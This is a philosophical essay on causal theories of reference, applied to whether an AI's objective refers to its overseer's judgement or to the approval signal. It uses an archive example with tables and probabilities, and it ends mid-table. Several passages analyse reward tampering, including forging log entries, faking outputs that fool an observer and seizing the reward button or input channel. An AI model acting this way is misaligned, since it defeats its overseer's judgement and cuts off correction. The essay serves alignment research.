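# Causal theories of reference and what an AI's objective is about: the person or the signal

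## What does it mean for an AI's objective to be about a person?

Causal theories of reference try to explain how a word or thought comes to stand for a particular thing. In causal theories of names, associated above all with the philosopher Saul Kripke, a name refers to whatever received it in an original act of naming, which a chain of speakers links to later uses. Causal theories of mental content apply a similar idea to thought. On these theories, a mental state is about dogs because dogs cause states of that kind in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the appeal of causal theories with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, so resemblance cannot make it a picture of Judy. It seems to be a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it.

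Philosophers developed these theories to explain human speech and thought, but the question of what a word or thought is about also arises for the objectives of AI systems trained or instructed to do what someone wants. That person's wishes reach the system only through a chain of causes, and the system's objective could be about any link in the chain. The answer matters for proposals to have an AI follow a particular person's instructions. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd (2024) argued that this approach avoids the hard problem of specifying human values precisely. In a later essay, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd still considers it probably the easier route, but leaves open how the system should identify that person or detect an impostor. The proposal assumes that an objective can be about a person.

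### The approval chain

Suppose Ada runs an archive and an AI transcribes handwritten letters for her. She reads each transcription against the original and judges whether it is good enough (J). If it is, her hand moves (H) and presses the "approve" key (K). The keypress writes an entry in a log (L), and the entry sets a state inside the AI (S), which the AI uses to learn what to do more of.

J → H → K → L → S

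As the AI gets better at earning approvals, it could be trying to secure Ada's satisfaction, her pressing the key, or the entry. Nobody usually has to choose between these because all three occur together, but when things go wrong, some occur without the others.

| What happens | Accurate transcription? | Ada satisfied (J)? | Key pressed (K)? | Entry reads "approved" (L)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada approves good work | yes | yes | yes | yes |
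| Ada overlooks a misread date | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ada spots the error, but her finger slips | no | no | yes | yes |
| A disk fault corrupts the entry | no | no | no | yes |

If the AI's objective is about the log, the AI has succeeded in all four rows. If it is about the key, the disk fault counts as a failure, and if it is about Ada's judgement, the slip also counts as one. In the second row, the AI has satisfied Ada without giving her the accurate letter she wanted, so an objective can be about the right person and still cover only her verdict.

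These are accidents, but a capable system could bring about their equivalents on purpose. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an undated article on AI alignment, describes a case similar to Ada's archive. Developers want an AI to put an apricot on a plate, and a human observer presses a reward button on seeing one there. The developers intend supplying an apricot to be the only effective way to get the reward. But the AI could make cheap fake apricots that fool the observer. It could also take control of the button, change what the button does to its input, or take over the input channel. In Ada's case, the equivalent of the fake would corrupt J, and the equivalents of the other three methods would bypass her and intervene at K, between K and S, and at S, respectively.

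### Content, and how an objective has it

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) uses "content" for the objects, properties and conditions that a representation refers to or is about. For example, a cook's thought about dinner might have the content that each person needs 150 grams of pasta. Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing it stands for. Content also determines when a representation is correct, which makes misrepresentation possible. Many philosophers regard that possibility as essential to representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004).

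Smoke shows why. There is a sense in which smoke in a forest means fire, but smoke in this sense is never mistaken: where there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning when Colleen is perfectly well, and is then false. S has to resemble the sentence if the AI is to count as wrong on the day of the disk fault. If S just means whatever brought it about, then on that day it meant a disk fault, and there was no error. (Philosophers call the difficulty of excluding such stray causes from the content the disjunction problem, and the difficulty of choosing among the links of a single chain the distality problem.)

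So far S looks like a belief, whereas an objective is more like a desire. Shea calls belief-like representations descriptive and desire-like ones directive. A descriptive representation is supposed to match how things are, and it is true or false. A directive one is supposed to bring about a condition, and it is satisfied once that condition holds. Producing a directive representation would be pointless if its condition already held, while the use of a descriptive one depends on its condition holding, or being likely to. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) points out that this distinction matters a lot for safety, since an AI that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has war as its goal. Chalmers also applies the distinction to very simple devices such as a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees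 and aims for it to be at 70, whether or not it has a mind.

Ada's AI therefore needs two representations, a record that approval has come in and the aim of getting it. If both are about J, then after the disk fault the record is false, the aim is unsatisfied, and the AI has been misled about its own success. If both are about L, the record is true, the aim is satisfied, and the AI has nothing to correct.

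Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes directive representations from triggers, which are states that reliably produce one specific behaviour. The squeezing of the heart distributes oxygen, but it isn't an instruction to distribute it. On Ward's account, a directive state represents an outcome only if it can help bring that outcome about through different behaviours. A script that prints "thank you" after each approval contains a mere trigger. An AI that wins approval sometimes by slowing down over bad handwriting, sometimes by flagging a doubtful word, and sometimes by asking Ada about a place name looks much more like a system with an aim. But Ward's test shows only that the AI is pursuing some outcome. It can't show whether that outcome is J, K or L, because all of these behaviours lead to all three.

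The developers' intentions can explain what the log entry means. The word "approved" has derived content, like "%" or a red octagonal road sign, which means that its meaning comes from how people use it. It is harder to explain the content of a state that steers the AI this way. The developers might say that the AI's objective is about satisfying Ada because they built the system to do that, but their intention has no effect when Ada's finger slips, and citing it does not explain what the AI will then pursue. A naturalistic account of content cannot rely on such intentions, because it can use only non-semantic facts such as causes, probabilities and histories of selection. Appealing to what a state is *for* does not avoid this problem if the purpose is simply the one its designer had in mind.

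Some people think software can only ever have derived content. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the objection that a goal belongs solely to the human operator an "old reflex". It answers the objection with the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking that site from another AI agent. The incident shows that an AI can pursue a goal no human gave it, but not that the goal's content was underived. The agents could have borrowed that content from the agent that supplied the goal, which could have borrowed it from the human language it learned. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises a more radical doubt. Every system with inputs and outputs can be well explained as pursuing some goal, so picking out the systems that meaningfully have goals requires a reference point, and the paper claims that the choice of reference point is arbitrary. If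 so, there may be no frame-independent fact about Ada's AI for a theory of reference to find. *Math for AI safety* acknowledges that precise definitions of an AI's goals and beliefs were still missing in September 2026.

The word "representation" can hide the gap, because machine learning engineers use it for almost any internal encoding. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) defend that usage as productive but insist that, in the philosophical sense, a representation must also play the right kind of role in the system. A pattern of activity in the AI that rises and falls with Ada's approval would be a representation in the engineers' sense, but finding it would not settle what the pattern is about.

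### Four things called an objective

"The AI's objective" can mean at least four things, and developers usually work with several of them at once. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, formally distinguishes three of them. A designer starts from an instruction and looks for a reward function, a rule that assigns scores. A learning algorithm uses the reward function and an environment to produce a policy, a way of acting. A separate measure then grades the policy's behaviour against the instruction. The learning algorithm does not receive the instruction, so the policy can inherit the instruction's reference only through the reward.

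A coded reward function is the simplest of the four. Ada's developers might write a line of code that awards one point whenever the log reads "approved". L is the only link of the approval chain that appears in that line. One can still say that the points are for pleasing Ada, but this is a clear case of derived content.

Instead of writing a reward function by hand, developers can train a neural network to predict how a human would rate a piece of behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes both options, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) allows for reward functions that combine human ratings with a written constitution. A learned reward model would be trained on Ada's past log entries and then score new transcriptions directly, without waiting for an entry. Its scores are estimates, and whether a score is wrong depends on what it is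 meant to estimate. Suppose Ada regularly overlooks misread dates. If the model gives full marks to a letter with a misread date, it has correctly predicted her judgement, her keypress and the log, and its score is wrong only as an estimate of what she wants.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) takes the last of these as the target. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables, and her assistant has to work out why. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook more vegetables. If she would rather have ice cream but is thinking of her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. The reward model is supposed to estimate the goals behind the person's choices, one step further back than J.

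The trained system may also have a learned internal goal, meaning whatever inside it organises its behaviour. This goal need not match the reward, so it may not be about the log even if the coded reward is. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) summarises the research on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. For example, Ada's AI could train on L and learn to aim for accurate letters, Ada's good opinion, or tidy punctuation.

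The last of the four is the written instruction, "Transcribe these letters to Ada's satisfaction." It has the best claim to be about Ada, because it is the only one that mentions her by name and its words have a public meaning that no fault in the log can alter. But the AI still has to form a goal on reading the instruction, and that goal may not refer to Ada even if the word "Ada" does.

### What a reward of 7 means

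Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself, even though it is a number in a program that anyone can inspect. Reward is syntax, a form of notation, and it gets a meaning only when something ties it to some content.

Abel and Ho start from a standard result in decision theory. If a utility function *u* represents someone's preferences, then so does any function *au* + *b* with *a* greater than zero. Suppose Ada approves *n* letters in a batch of 100. Scoring each approval 1 and each rejection 0 gives a total of *n*. Scoring them 7 and 0 gives 7*n*, and scoring them 12 and 5 gives 7*n* + 500. All three schemes rank the possible outcomes in the same order, so the 7 and the 12 have no meaning of their own. Abel and Ho take the shared ranking to be the meaning, so that a reward function refers to a preference among policies. In the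 simplest version, the preference just divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Some of these divisions can't be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the most recent state.

This gives reward a meaning, but that meaning doesn't settle whether the reward is about Ada or the log. If the AI can transcribe carefully, transcribe carelessly, or forge an entry by writing "approved" straight into the log, a reward for L ranks forgery highest and a reward for J ranks it lowest. But if forgery is unavailable, Ada's finger never slips, and the disk never fails, the two rewards rank the remaining policies identically. On Abel and Ho's account they then have the same meaning, much as the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly equivalent. Yet the question about Ada was whether the AI would serve J or L if they ever differed.

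Abel and Ho go on to discuss a more general setting, from work by Bowling and colleagues in 2023, in which it is even harder for an objective to be about Ada. The agent never has access to the state of the world, only to a stream of observations, so its objective can only be to steer that stream. Ada's judgement can enter such an objective only through the traces it leaves in S. If the objective is still about her, something must connect those traces to her and not just to the log. The first candidate is the chain of causes that produced them.

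## Why does a causal link to a person not settle that the objective is about them?

The example of Judy's photograph and her twin comes from a 1977 paper by the philosopher Dennis Stampe, which did much to start modern interest in causal theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a photograph can be of Judy without looking much like her, so even without the twin, resemblance doesn't settle who the photograph is of.

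Jerry Fodor, who became both a leading critic and a leading defender of causal theories, added to the case for them in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). Causation generally runs one way, as representation does, whereas resemblance runs both ways. A portrait represents its sitter, but the sitter doesn't represent the portrait. Causation also holds between particular things, so if one tiger left these prints, another tiger did not, however alike they are. And causes are part of the natural world if anything is, so a theory based on them has some chance of explaining content without assuming it.

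Suppose Ada has a colleague, Ben, whose opinion of a transcription always matches hers. Anyone who knew this could learn what Ben would think of a letter by reading Ada's log. The log still isn't a record of Ben's opinions, because he had no part in making it. Fodor makes the same point with a portrait of Mao. Someone who knows that Mao has a double can learn from the picture that the double is bald, but the picture is still a portrait of Mao.

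Requiring a causal link therefore rules out Ben and everyone else outside the approval chain, but it doesn't settle which of the things in the chain the objective is about.

### The crude causal theory

Fodor called the simplest proposal of this kind the "crude causal theory". *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor by the philosopher Robert Cummins, describes the theory, drawing on Fodor's 1987 book. On this theory, each occurrence of a symbol denotes whatever caused it, and the symbol itself expresses the property whose instances reliably cause its occurrences.

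The second half matters more for Ada's AI, because S occurs every time an approval comes in, whereas a photograph is taken once and has one sitter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stampe's theory relates individual things, while Fodor's relates properties by way of laws. On Fodor's version, S is about Ada's approval if there is a lawlike connection between her approving and S occurring.

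The causal account fits the AI's record of approval better than its aim. The aim of winning approval exists before any approval does, so approval can't cause it. Fodor avoids this problem by supposing that beliefs and desires use the same inner symbols. If a symbol S means that Ada approves, then a desire built from S is a desire for Ada's approval. The aim then takes its content from the record, so any mistake about the record carries over to the aim.

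### The cat on the keyboard

One evening Ada's cat walks across her desk and steps on the "approve" key while a bad transcription is on the screen. The log reads "approved", and S occurs. We would naturally say that the AI has been misled, because S means that Ada approves and she didn't. But the crude theory implies that S is true here. Both Ada's approval and the cat's step cause S, so on that theory S means "Ada approves or the cat steps there", and the cat did step there.

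This is the disjunction problem, and Fodor's 1984 argument shows why the disjunctive content is hard to reject. If correlation gives a symbol its content, the content ought to be whatever the symbol correlates with best. Suppose S has occurred 1,000 times, 990 times because Ada approved and 10 times because the cat stepped on the key. "Ada approved" was true in 99% of those cases, but "Ada approved or the cat stepped on the key" was true in all of them, so S correlates better with the disjunction.

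Cummins argues that we can't exclude the cat as too unreliable a cause, because any cause becomes reliable once we describe the circumstances in enough detail. A cat of that weight, stepping on that key with that screen open, will produce S every time. Some errors are also regular. A person who can't tell shrews from mice will think "mouse" at every shrew, and a hungry cat may cross the desk at six every evening. If the AI's aim has the disjunctive content, letting the cat into the study at six is as good a way of achieving it as transcribing well.

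Stray causes can occur without any mistake. If someone asks what kind of animal is called Fido, the question makes people think of dogs, though they haven't mistaken anything for a dog. Ada's AI might likewise activate S while working out how a doubtful letter could win approval. Its planning would then be a cause of S, so a theory of content also has to exclude that planning from what S represents.

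The problem with accepting the disjunction is that we could do the same in every case of apparent error. According to Fodor, causal theories have trouble separating what a state represents from what makes it true. Something merely possible can't cause anything. So if the cause of a state fixes the condition under which it is true, that condition has always been met by the time the state occurs, and the state can never be false. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober allow that a theory may treat some kinds of belief as infallible, but they hold that a theory goes too far if it makes misrepresentation impossible. For Ada's AI, the content of S would be a list of whatever causes S. That list would include forged entries, so a forged entry would satisfy the objective.

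The crude theory also has trouble with approvals that don't cause S. Sometimes Ada approves of a letter over lunch but never presses the key. Cummins explains why cases like this forced Fodor to require that *all* instances of a property cause the symbol. If only some cats cause a "cat" thought, then the thought seems to be about only those cats. By the same reasoning, S would be about only the approvals that Ada logs, and an AI that pleased her at lunch would have made no progress on its objective. A defender of the theory could reply that her lunchtime approval *would* have caused S under the right conditions, but for a thinking system those conditions include paying attention and drawing the right inferences from the right knowledge, which are the sort of things the theory was supposed to explain.

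### Every link is a cause

Locking the cat out does not solve the distality problem. On an ordinary working day, Ada's judgement causes S, but so do the nerves in her arm, her hand, the key, the switch under it, the current in the cable and the log entry. In a parallel example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone hears a dog, and their thought might be about the dog, the sound, the vibration of the eardrum or the movement of a small bone in the middle ear. A causal theory needs to explain why the objective is about J rather than a later cause, such as the key, or an earlier one, such as the letter in front of Ada or the teacher who taught her to read old handwriting.

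Roche and Sober separate the two problems by time. The disjunction problem concerns what else could have occurred at the same point in the causal chain, and the distality problem concerns earlier and later points. The cat is an alternative cause to Ada, whereas the log entry is part of the same chain as her. A theory can therefore rule out one of them without ruling out the other.

The easiest way to keep the cat out of what S is about is to say that S is about the log. Ada and the cat both cause S through a log entry, so "the log reads 'approved'" covers both cases without an "or". This reading also allows for error, since a fault in the AI's memory could set S while the log is empty. Anyone looking for a single common cause of S will therefore settle on L. Roche and Sober found that none of the purely probabilistic theories they examined could solve both problems together.

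Stampe's photograph has the same difficulty. The light from Judy's face and the image it formed on the film were both nearer causes of the picture than she was. Nobody calls it a picture of an image on film, but that may be because of how people use photographs. Fodor takes this view of tree rings, which he thinks represent a tree's age only through an observer's interests. The content of the AI's objective can't depend on an observer in this way if it is to help explain what the AI does when nobody is looking.

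### Normal conditions

Stampe's own repair uses the example of tree rings. A stump with twelve rings came from a twelve-year-old tree if the weather was normal. In a very bad year the tree may add no ring, and then the count is wrong. So one might say that a state means whatever causes it under normal conditions, and that it misrepresents when something else causes it.

Normally, in Ada's archive, the cat is elsewhere, the disk works and fingers don't slip. Under these conditions, only her approval starts the chain, so S means that she approves. This agrees with the initial judgment that the cat, the disk fault and the slip all give the AI a false record.

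But the intermediaries are there even in normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection, which Fodor discussed for his own theory. A dog in good light, at the proper distance and with nothing in the way, still causes a thought by causing a pattern on the retina. Appealing to normal conditions makes the problem worse for the approval chain. It leaves only the cases in which judgement, hand, key and entry occur together, which excludes the only cases that could tell them apart.

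Another of Fodor's 1984 objections concerns the line between a cause and a background condition. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies slightly with the temperatures of the body and the air, so it tracks whichever one changes while the other is held fixed. Nothing about the coin makes one temperature the thing it represents and the other a condition for representing it properly. Similarly, the log's entries vary with Ada's opinion while the equipment works. If she approved every letter for a month, the entries would vary with the state of the equipment, and a technician could use them to find faults.

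A second objection is that even if S means Ada's approval when conditions are normal, it may not mean the same when they aren't. Fodor imagines insects whose boring leaves marks like extra rings in a tree. Under normal conditions, the rings in that trunk would have represented its age. It doesn't follow that the insects' rings misrepresent its age, because they might correctly represent the insects' work. Similarly, S might mean "Ada approves" on days when the cat is out and "Ada approves or the cat steps there" on days when it is in. Ruling this out requires a reason to carry the normal meaning over to abnormal conditions, and such a reason would already solve the disjunction problem.

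It is also unclear what counts as normal. If "normal" means "usual", normal conditions include a cat that crosses the desk every evening. If it means "as the system ought to work", that standard needs a source. Fodor noticed that the convincing examples, his own included, all involve devices with a purpose. When a voltmeter with corroded terminals reads zero, everyone takes this as a wrong reading of the voltage rather than a right reading of "no voltage or corroded terminals", because they know what a voltmeter is for. An artefact's purpose seems to depend on what somebody intended it for, so this repair brings intention back. Fodor hoped that natural purposes might work better, and for an AI the obvious candidates are the functions that selection and training produce.

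### Asymmetric dependence

By 1987 Fodor had a different idea, revised in 1990, that doesn't require a situation in which only the right cause operates. Other things can cause the thought any number of times, as long as they do so only because the right cause does. Foxes at a distance make people think "dog", but only because dogs make people think "dog". The dependence doesn't run the other way, since dogs would still produce the thought if everybody became expert at recognising foxes.

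The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the theory to three clauses. A symbol means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause the symbol;
2. whenever something other than an X actually causes the symbol, its power to do so depends on the law in clause 1, and that law doesn't depend on it in return;
3. the dependence is synchronic, so that breaking the first law at a given moment would break the others at that same moment.

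"Law" has a loose sense here. In *A Theory of Reference*, one of his Gifford Lectures, Hilary Putnam compares Fodor's laws with those of geology, which hold "other things being equal" and allow exceptions. The third clause rules out dependence that is only historical. A dog that salivates at a bell does so because food once made it salivate, but its salivation doesn't mean food.

The theory is meant to exclude the cat because the cat's influence on S depends on Ada's, but not the other way around. The cat affects S through a key that is there for Ada. If the AI ignored the key, S would stop responding to Ada, and the cat would lose its influence too. If Ada covered the key whenever she left the room, S would stop responding to the cat but would still respond to her approvals. On this account, S means that Ada approves, so it is false when the cat steps on the key.

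That argument breaks the chain in a different place each time. The table shows what happens when each connection breaks on its own.

| Connection broken | Ada's approval still causes S? | The cat still causes S? | An "approved" entry still causes S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada stops using the key | no | yes | yes |
| A cover keeps the cat off the key | yes | no | yes |
| The key no longer writes to the log | no | no | yes |
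| The AI no longer reads the log | no | no | no |

If Ada stops using the key, the cat can still set off S, so the cat's influence doesn't depend on hers. Cummins raised this objection with mice and shrews. Shrews cause "mouse" thoughts because both animals look mousey. The link from shrews breaks if one learns to see how they differ from mice, and the link from mice breaks if mousey looks no longer produce the thought. The required asymmetry appears only if the two breaks come at different places. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against a rule that puts them there, but he doubts that a theory that needs such a rule still explains why the thought is about mice.

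### Why the log entry wins

The last column of the table is a bigger problem for Ada than the cat is. We can see this by taking L as the candidate for what S means and going through the clauses.

It is a law of this system that an "approved" entry causes S, so clause 1 holds. For clause 2, suppose the AI stops reading the log, which breaks the law connecting entries to S. Ada's approvals then stop causing S too, since they reached it only through the log. Now suppose instead that the law connecting Ada to S breaks, because she stops using the key or the key stops writing to the log. An entry that got into the log some other way would still cause S. So Ada's connection to S depends on the log's connection to S, but not the other way around. The same holds for the cat. Clause 3 holds too, because Ada's approvals stop causing S as soon as the AI is cut off from the log.

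L therefore passes the test, and J fails it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches the same result for an imaginary creature that detects dogs only by a single visual pattern. Its thought means the pattern, because if dogs looked different they would no longer cause the thought, but the pattern still would.

The log isn't special either. If the AI copies each entry into working memory before S is set, the copy stands to the entry as the entry stood to Ada. With one channel, asymmetric dependence always favours the nearest link. The cat then no longer matters, because its entry is a genuine entry and the AI's record is true, but an AI that forged entries would also be achieving its objective.

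Real creatures perceive dogs through more than one pattern, and Ada might have several channels too. Suppose she can approve by key, by email, by speaking into a microphone, or by nodding at a camera. The link from Ada to S no longer depends on the link from email to S, because if the email link broke she could still set S in the other three ways. The link from the microphone to S doesn't depend on the email link either. But none of the channels' links depends on the link from Ada, because an email in her name would still set S even if she gave up all four methods. That leaves no link on which all the others depend, so Fodor's conditions give S no content.

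One candidate does survive this, the whole list: an entry, an email, a recorded word or a nod. If nothing on that list could cause S, Ada couldn't either, but the items on the list could still cause S if Ada couldn't. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, states this objection in terms of cows and quotes Fodor's answer from 1990. People use background theories to recognise cows, so almost any glimpse, sound or smell can produce a "cow" thought in someone suitably prepared. The list of sensory patterns is therefore open-ended, and Fodor holds that a basic symbol can't mean an open-ended list, which leaves only the cow as a candidate.

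Boghossian thinks there is room to doubt this answer and accepts it only for the sake of argument. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenged both of Fodor's reasons for thinking his theory safe from nearby causes. Even if the answer works for people and cows, it doesn't help Ada in the archive case as described, because her AI has four inputs and its developers could list them. The answer would be stronger for a system that kept finding new ways to recognise her approval.

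Boghossian's own objection is that Fodor's theory still relies on special conditions. On his analysis, asymmetric dependence implies that a symbol means whatever causes it in the closest possible world where only one sort of thing can cause it. For S to mean Ada's approval, that would have to be a world in which only her approval sets S, and the key and the log through which she reaches it do not. Fodor agrees that his theory implies such worlds, but points out that they break the laws of nature, whereas defenders of normal conditions need situations that could really occur. That distinguishes the two theories, but it doesn't make it easier to say how close a world is in which Ada's opinion sets a state in a computer without any equipment in between.

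### Ada's twin

The theory's use of laws creates another problem. Laws connect properties, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no law connects a representation to an individual such as Ada. Suppose Ada has an identical twin, Ida, who sits at the same desk and judges transcriptions in the same way. Any change that stopped the system responding to one twin would stop it responding to the other, so the dependence runs both ways and clause 2 fails for each of them. The encyclopedia describes the same problem for jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart. On Fodor's conditions, a thought that both minerals caused could mean neither jadeite nor nephrite, nor even jade. Stampe's causal theory could distinguish Judy from Trudy, but Fodor's lawlike version can't.

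Fodor's 1990 version restores some of this protection by adding the condition that Xs must actually have caused the symbol at some time (Uslu 2024, *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*). This excludes Ida if she has never been near the archive, but not once she has covered for her sister. Boghossian imagines a substance that no human being could ever distinguish from water. The history condition keeps it out of the meaning of "water" if it exists only on Pluto, but not if traces of it in our lakes have occasionally caused people to say "water". Most people would still call the substance an impurity, and would think of Ida as a stand-in.

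### Setting the state directly

Clause 2 applies to everything that actually causes the symbol, including causes that have nothing to do with perception. Adams and Aizawa raised this as a problem in the early 1990s. A microelectrode in the right place, a drug, a tumour or a blow to the head could produce the pattern of brain activity that makes up someone's "cow" thought. The electrode's ability to produce that pattern doesn't seem to depend on cows' ability to produce it. If almost any brain event has some possible cause of this kind, then clause 2 will rarely or never hold, and the theory will apply to hardly any actual thoughts.

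Surgeons seldom use electrodes to make people think of cows, but developers routinely set values in a computer's memory. A developer testing how the AI learns from approval can write S directly while Ada is on holiday and the log is switched off. The developer's power over S doesn't depend on Ada's or the log's, so J and L both fail clause 2 as soon as this has happened once.

Uslu defends Fodor by treating such causes as secondary. A drug can trigger thoughts of cows only in someone who already knows what a cow looks like, much as a woman raised in a black-and-white room can't imagine red until she has seen it. The link from cows would then be the real cause, and the drug would exploit it. This is plausible as a claim about how people come to have the thought. But clause 3 rules out dependence on the past, and the electrode would still work if cows now stopped causing the thought. The defence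 is even weaker for the AI, because a developer can write the same value into a newly installed copy that has never received an approval. The value may well not yet mean approval in the new copy, but Fodor can't reply that way, since his dependences are supposed to explain meaning.

### Where the dependence comes from

The most general complaint about the theory is that it assumes the meaning it is supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts this as a question about mechanism: if a "dog" thought is a set of chemical events in a brain, why should foxes be able to cause those events only because dogs can? The natural answer is that the thought means *dog*, and that people associate foxes with dogs or mistake one for the other. But that answer uses the meaning to explain the dependence, and the theory is supposed to do the reverse.

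The switch under Ada's key closes when anything heavy enough presses it, so the cat has the same mechanical access to S as Ada, and its access does not depend on hers. Their access seems different because we think a keypress counts as approval only when Ada means it, but then we are assuming that the system's record is about Ada's judgement.

The explanation also seems to run backwards in a story by Cummins. A tribe needs a mouse for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews. One of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse. She would not respond to shrews as she does if the tribe didn't want mice, and she would not respond to mice if she hadn't practised on shrews, so neither link is more basic. Her inner symbol still seems to mean *mouse*, and Cummins thinks this is why she makes an error when a shrew sets it off. Developers who trained Ada's AI with an actor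 at her desk would be doing much the same. Fodor answers that only present dispositions count, however the symbol was learned. Cummins finds this ad hoc. It would also mean that a newly trained AI's symbol is about anyone who could now set it off, both Ada and the actor.

Putnam argues that Fodor's "what if" questions already assume meaning. If cats didn't make people say "cat", the most obvious explanation would be that the word referred to something else, but a theory meant to explain reference can't assume facts about reference. If Fodor may use this explanation anyway, so may his critics. People who pretend to be soldiers also make others say "soldier". If they didn't, that too would probably be because the word meant something else, in which case real soldiers wouldn't make people say it either. Each effect would then depend on the other, whereas Fodor's theory requires the pretenders'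 effect to depend on the real soldiers' and not the reverse.

Putnam doubts that a theory of reference can even take the notion of a cause for granted. When a pressure cooker with a stuck valve explodes, people say the valve caused it and don't mention the absence of holes elsewhere in the pot, though the explosion needed that too. What people call the cause depends on their interests, and to be interested in something they must already be able to think about it. If every contributing factor counted equally, the developers' code would be a cause of S. The code would contribute whenever S occurred, even if Ada stopped approving things, and her approvals would do nothing without it, so on that reading S is about the code.

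Fodor had two replies. In 1987 he argued that a naturalistic theory needs only a reliable connection between the symbol and the thing. The mechanism behind that connection may involve knowledge and inference, but the theory doesn't have to mention them. Cummins objects that this picks out the right mechanism without explaining it, like defining caloric, the fluid people once took heat to be, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove.

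The other reply, as Putnam reconstructs it, is that geologists talk about causes, laws that hold other things being equal, and what would have happened under different conditions. Nobody thinks this makes geology assume facts about meaning, so a theory of content may use the same tools. Putnam answers that human interests play a part in geology too. But even if Fodor is right, keyboards, cables and disks also obey laws of this kind, and those laws make Ada's influence on S depend on the log.

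## Can statistics or training data single out the person?

On Fodor's theory, what S is about depends on which of S's causes would lose its influence if another did. How often each cause occurs and how reliably S follows it do not matter. Ada's developers could easily measure both. If S correlates more closely with Ada's judgement than with anything else, perhaps that makes S about her judgement.

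Roche and Sober tested this idea systematically in work published online in 2019. What they call a purely probabilistic causal theory determines a state's content using only a list of the state's possible causes and the probabilities that connect them with it. The probabilities have to be objective, as long-run frequencies are, because degrees of belief already have content, which is what the theory is trying to explain.

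### What a theory has to get right

To test a theory on the disjunction problem, suppose that S sometimes occurs when Ada approves and sometimes when the cat steps on the key, and that the two never happen together. S could mean "Ada approves", "the cat steps on the key", or "one or the other". The theory passes if, for at least one set of probabilities, it picks "Ada approves" and rejects the alternatives.

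The test for the distality problem uses three links in a row: the transcription is accurate, Ada approves it, and the log reads "approved". Each link raises the probability of the later links and of S. The theory passes if, on at least one set of probabilities, it picks out Ada's approval and rules out the other two links.

This test also assumes that nearer causes screen off further ones. The log entry screens off Ada's judgement from S if, once we know whether there is an entry, learning that Ada approved doesn't change the probability of S. Writing P(S | L) for the probability of S given L:

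- P(S | L and J) = P(S | L)
- P(S | not L and J) = P(S | not L)

Ada's log fits this description, because the AI reads "approved" in the same way whether Ada or a disk fault put it there.

A theory needs only one favourable set of probabilities to pass the test, however unrealistic that set is. Roche and Sober therefore regard passing as a minor victory and failing as fatal.

### The approval chain in numbers

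This example leaves out Ada's hand and assumes she approves half the letters. She presses the key for 95% of the letters she approves and, by mistake, for 5% of those she rejects. The log misses 1% of her keypresses and shows an entry for 1% of the letters for which she didn't press the key. The AI makes errors at the same rates when it reads the log.

The probability of S given an entry is 0.99. Given a keypress, it is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.980, because a keypress can lead to S through two correct copies or through two errors that cancel out. Given Ada's approval, it is 0.95 × 0.980 + 0.05 × 0.020 = 0.932, because approval leads to S mostly through a keypress and very occasionally without one.

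| Link | Probability of S given the link | Rise above S's usual 0.5 | Information S carries about the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada approves (J) | 0.932 | 0.432 | 0.64 bits |
| Key pressed (K) | 0.980 | 0.480 | 0.86 bits |
| Entry reads "approved" (L) | 0.990 | 0.490 | 0.92 bits |

The log comes out ahead on every measure, and this doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Roche and Sober's proof uses an equation that follows from screening off:

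P(S | J) − P(S) = [P(L | J) − P(L)] / [1 − P(L)] × [P(S | L) − P(S)]

The left side is the amount by which Ada's approval raises the probability of S, and the last bracket is the amount by which an entry raises it. The fraction between them measures how reliably approval produces an entry. Here P(L | J) is 0.941, so the fraction is 0.441 / 0.5 = 0.882, and 0.882 × 0.49 gives the 0.432 in the table. Ada can influence S only through the log, so if her approval doesn't guarantee an entry, the fraction is below 1 and her approval raises the probability of S by less than an entry does. Better equipment would narrow this gap, but even perfect equipment would only make the two amounts equal.

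### Seven theories and their combinations

Roche and Sober consider four types of theory, most of them modelled on other philosophers' proposals. In the table, "yes" means the theory can succeed on at least one set of probabilities.

| Type | S means X if | Can it exclude "Ada or the cat"? | Can it exclude the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | X is certain given S | no | no |
| Maximum probability | S is certain given X | yes | no |
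| Raised probability | X and S make each other more probable | yes | no |
| Highest probability | X is more probable given S than any other cause is | no | yes |
| Highest probability | S is more probable given X than given any other cause | yes | no |
| Highest confirmation | S raises X's probability more than any other cause's | yes | no |
| Highest confirmation | X raises S's probability more than any other cause does | yes | no |

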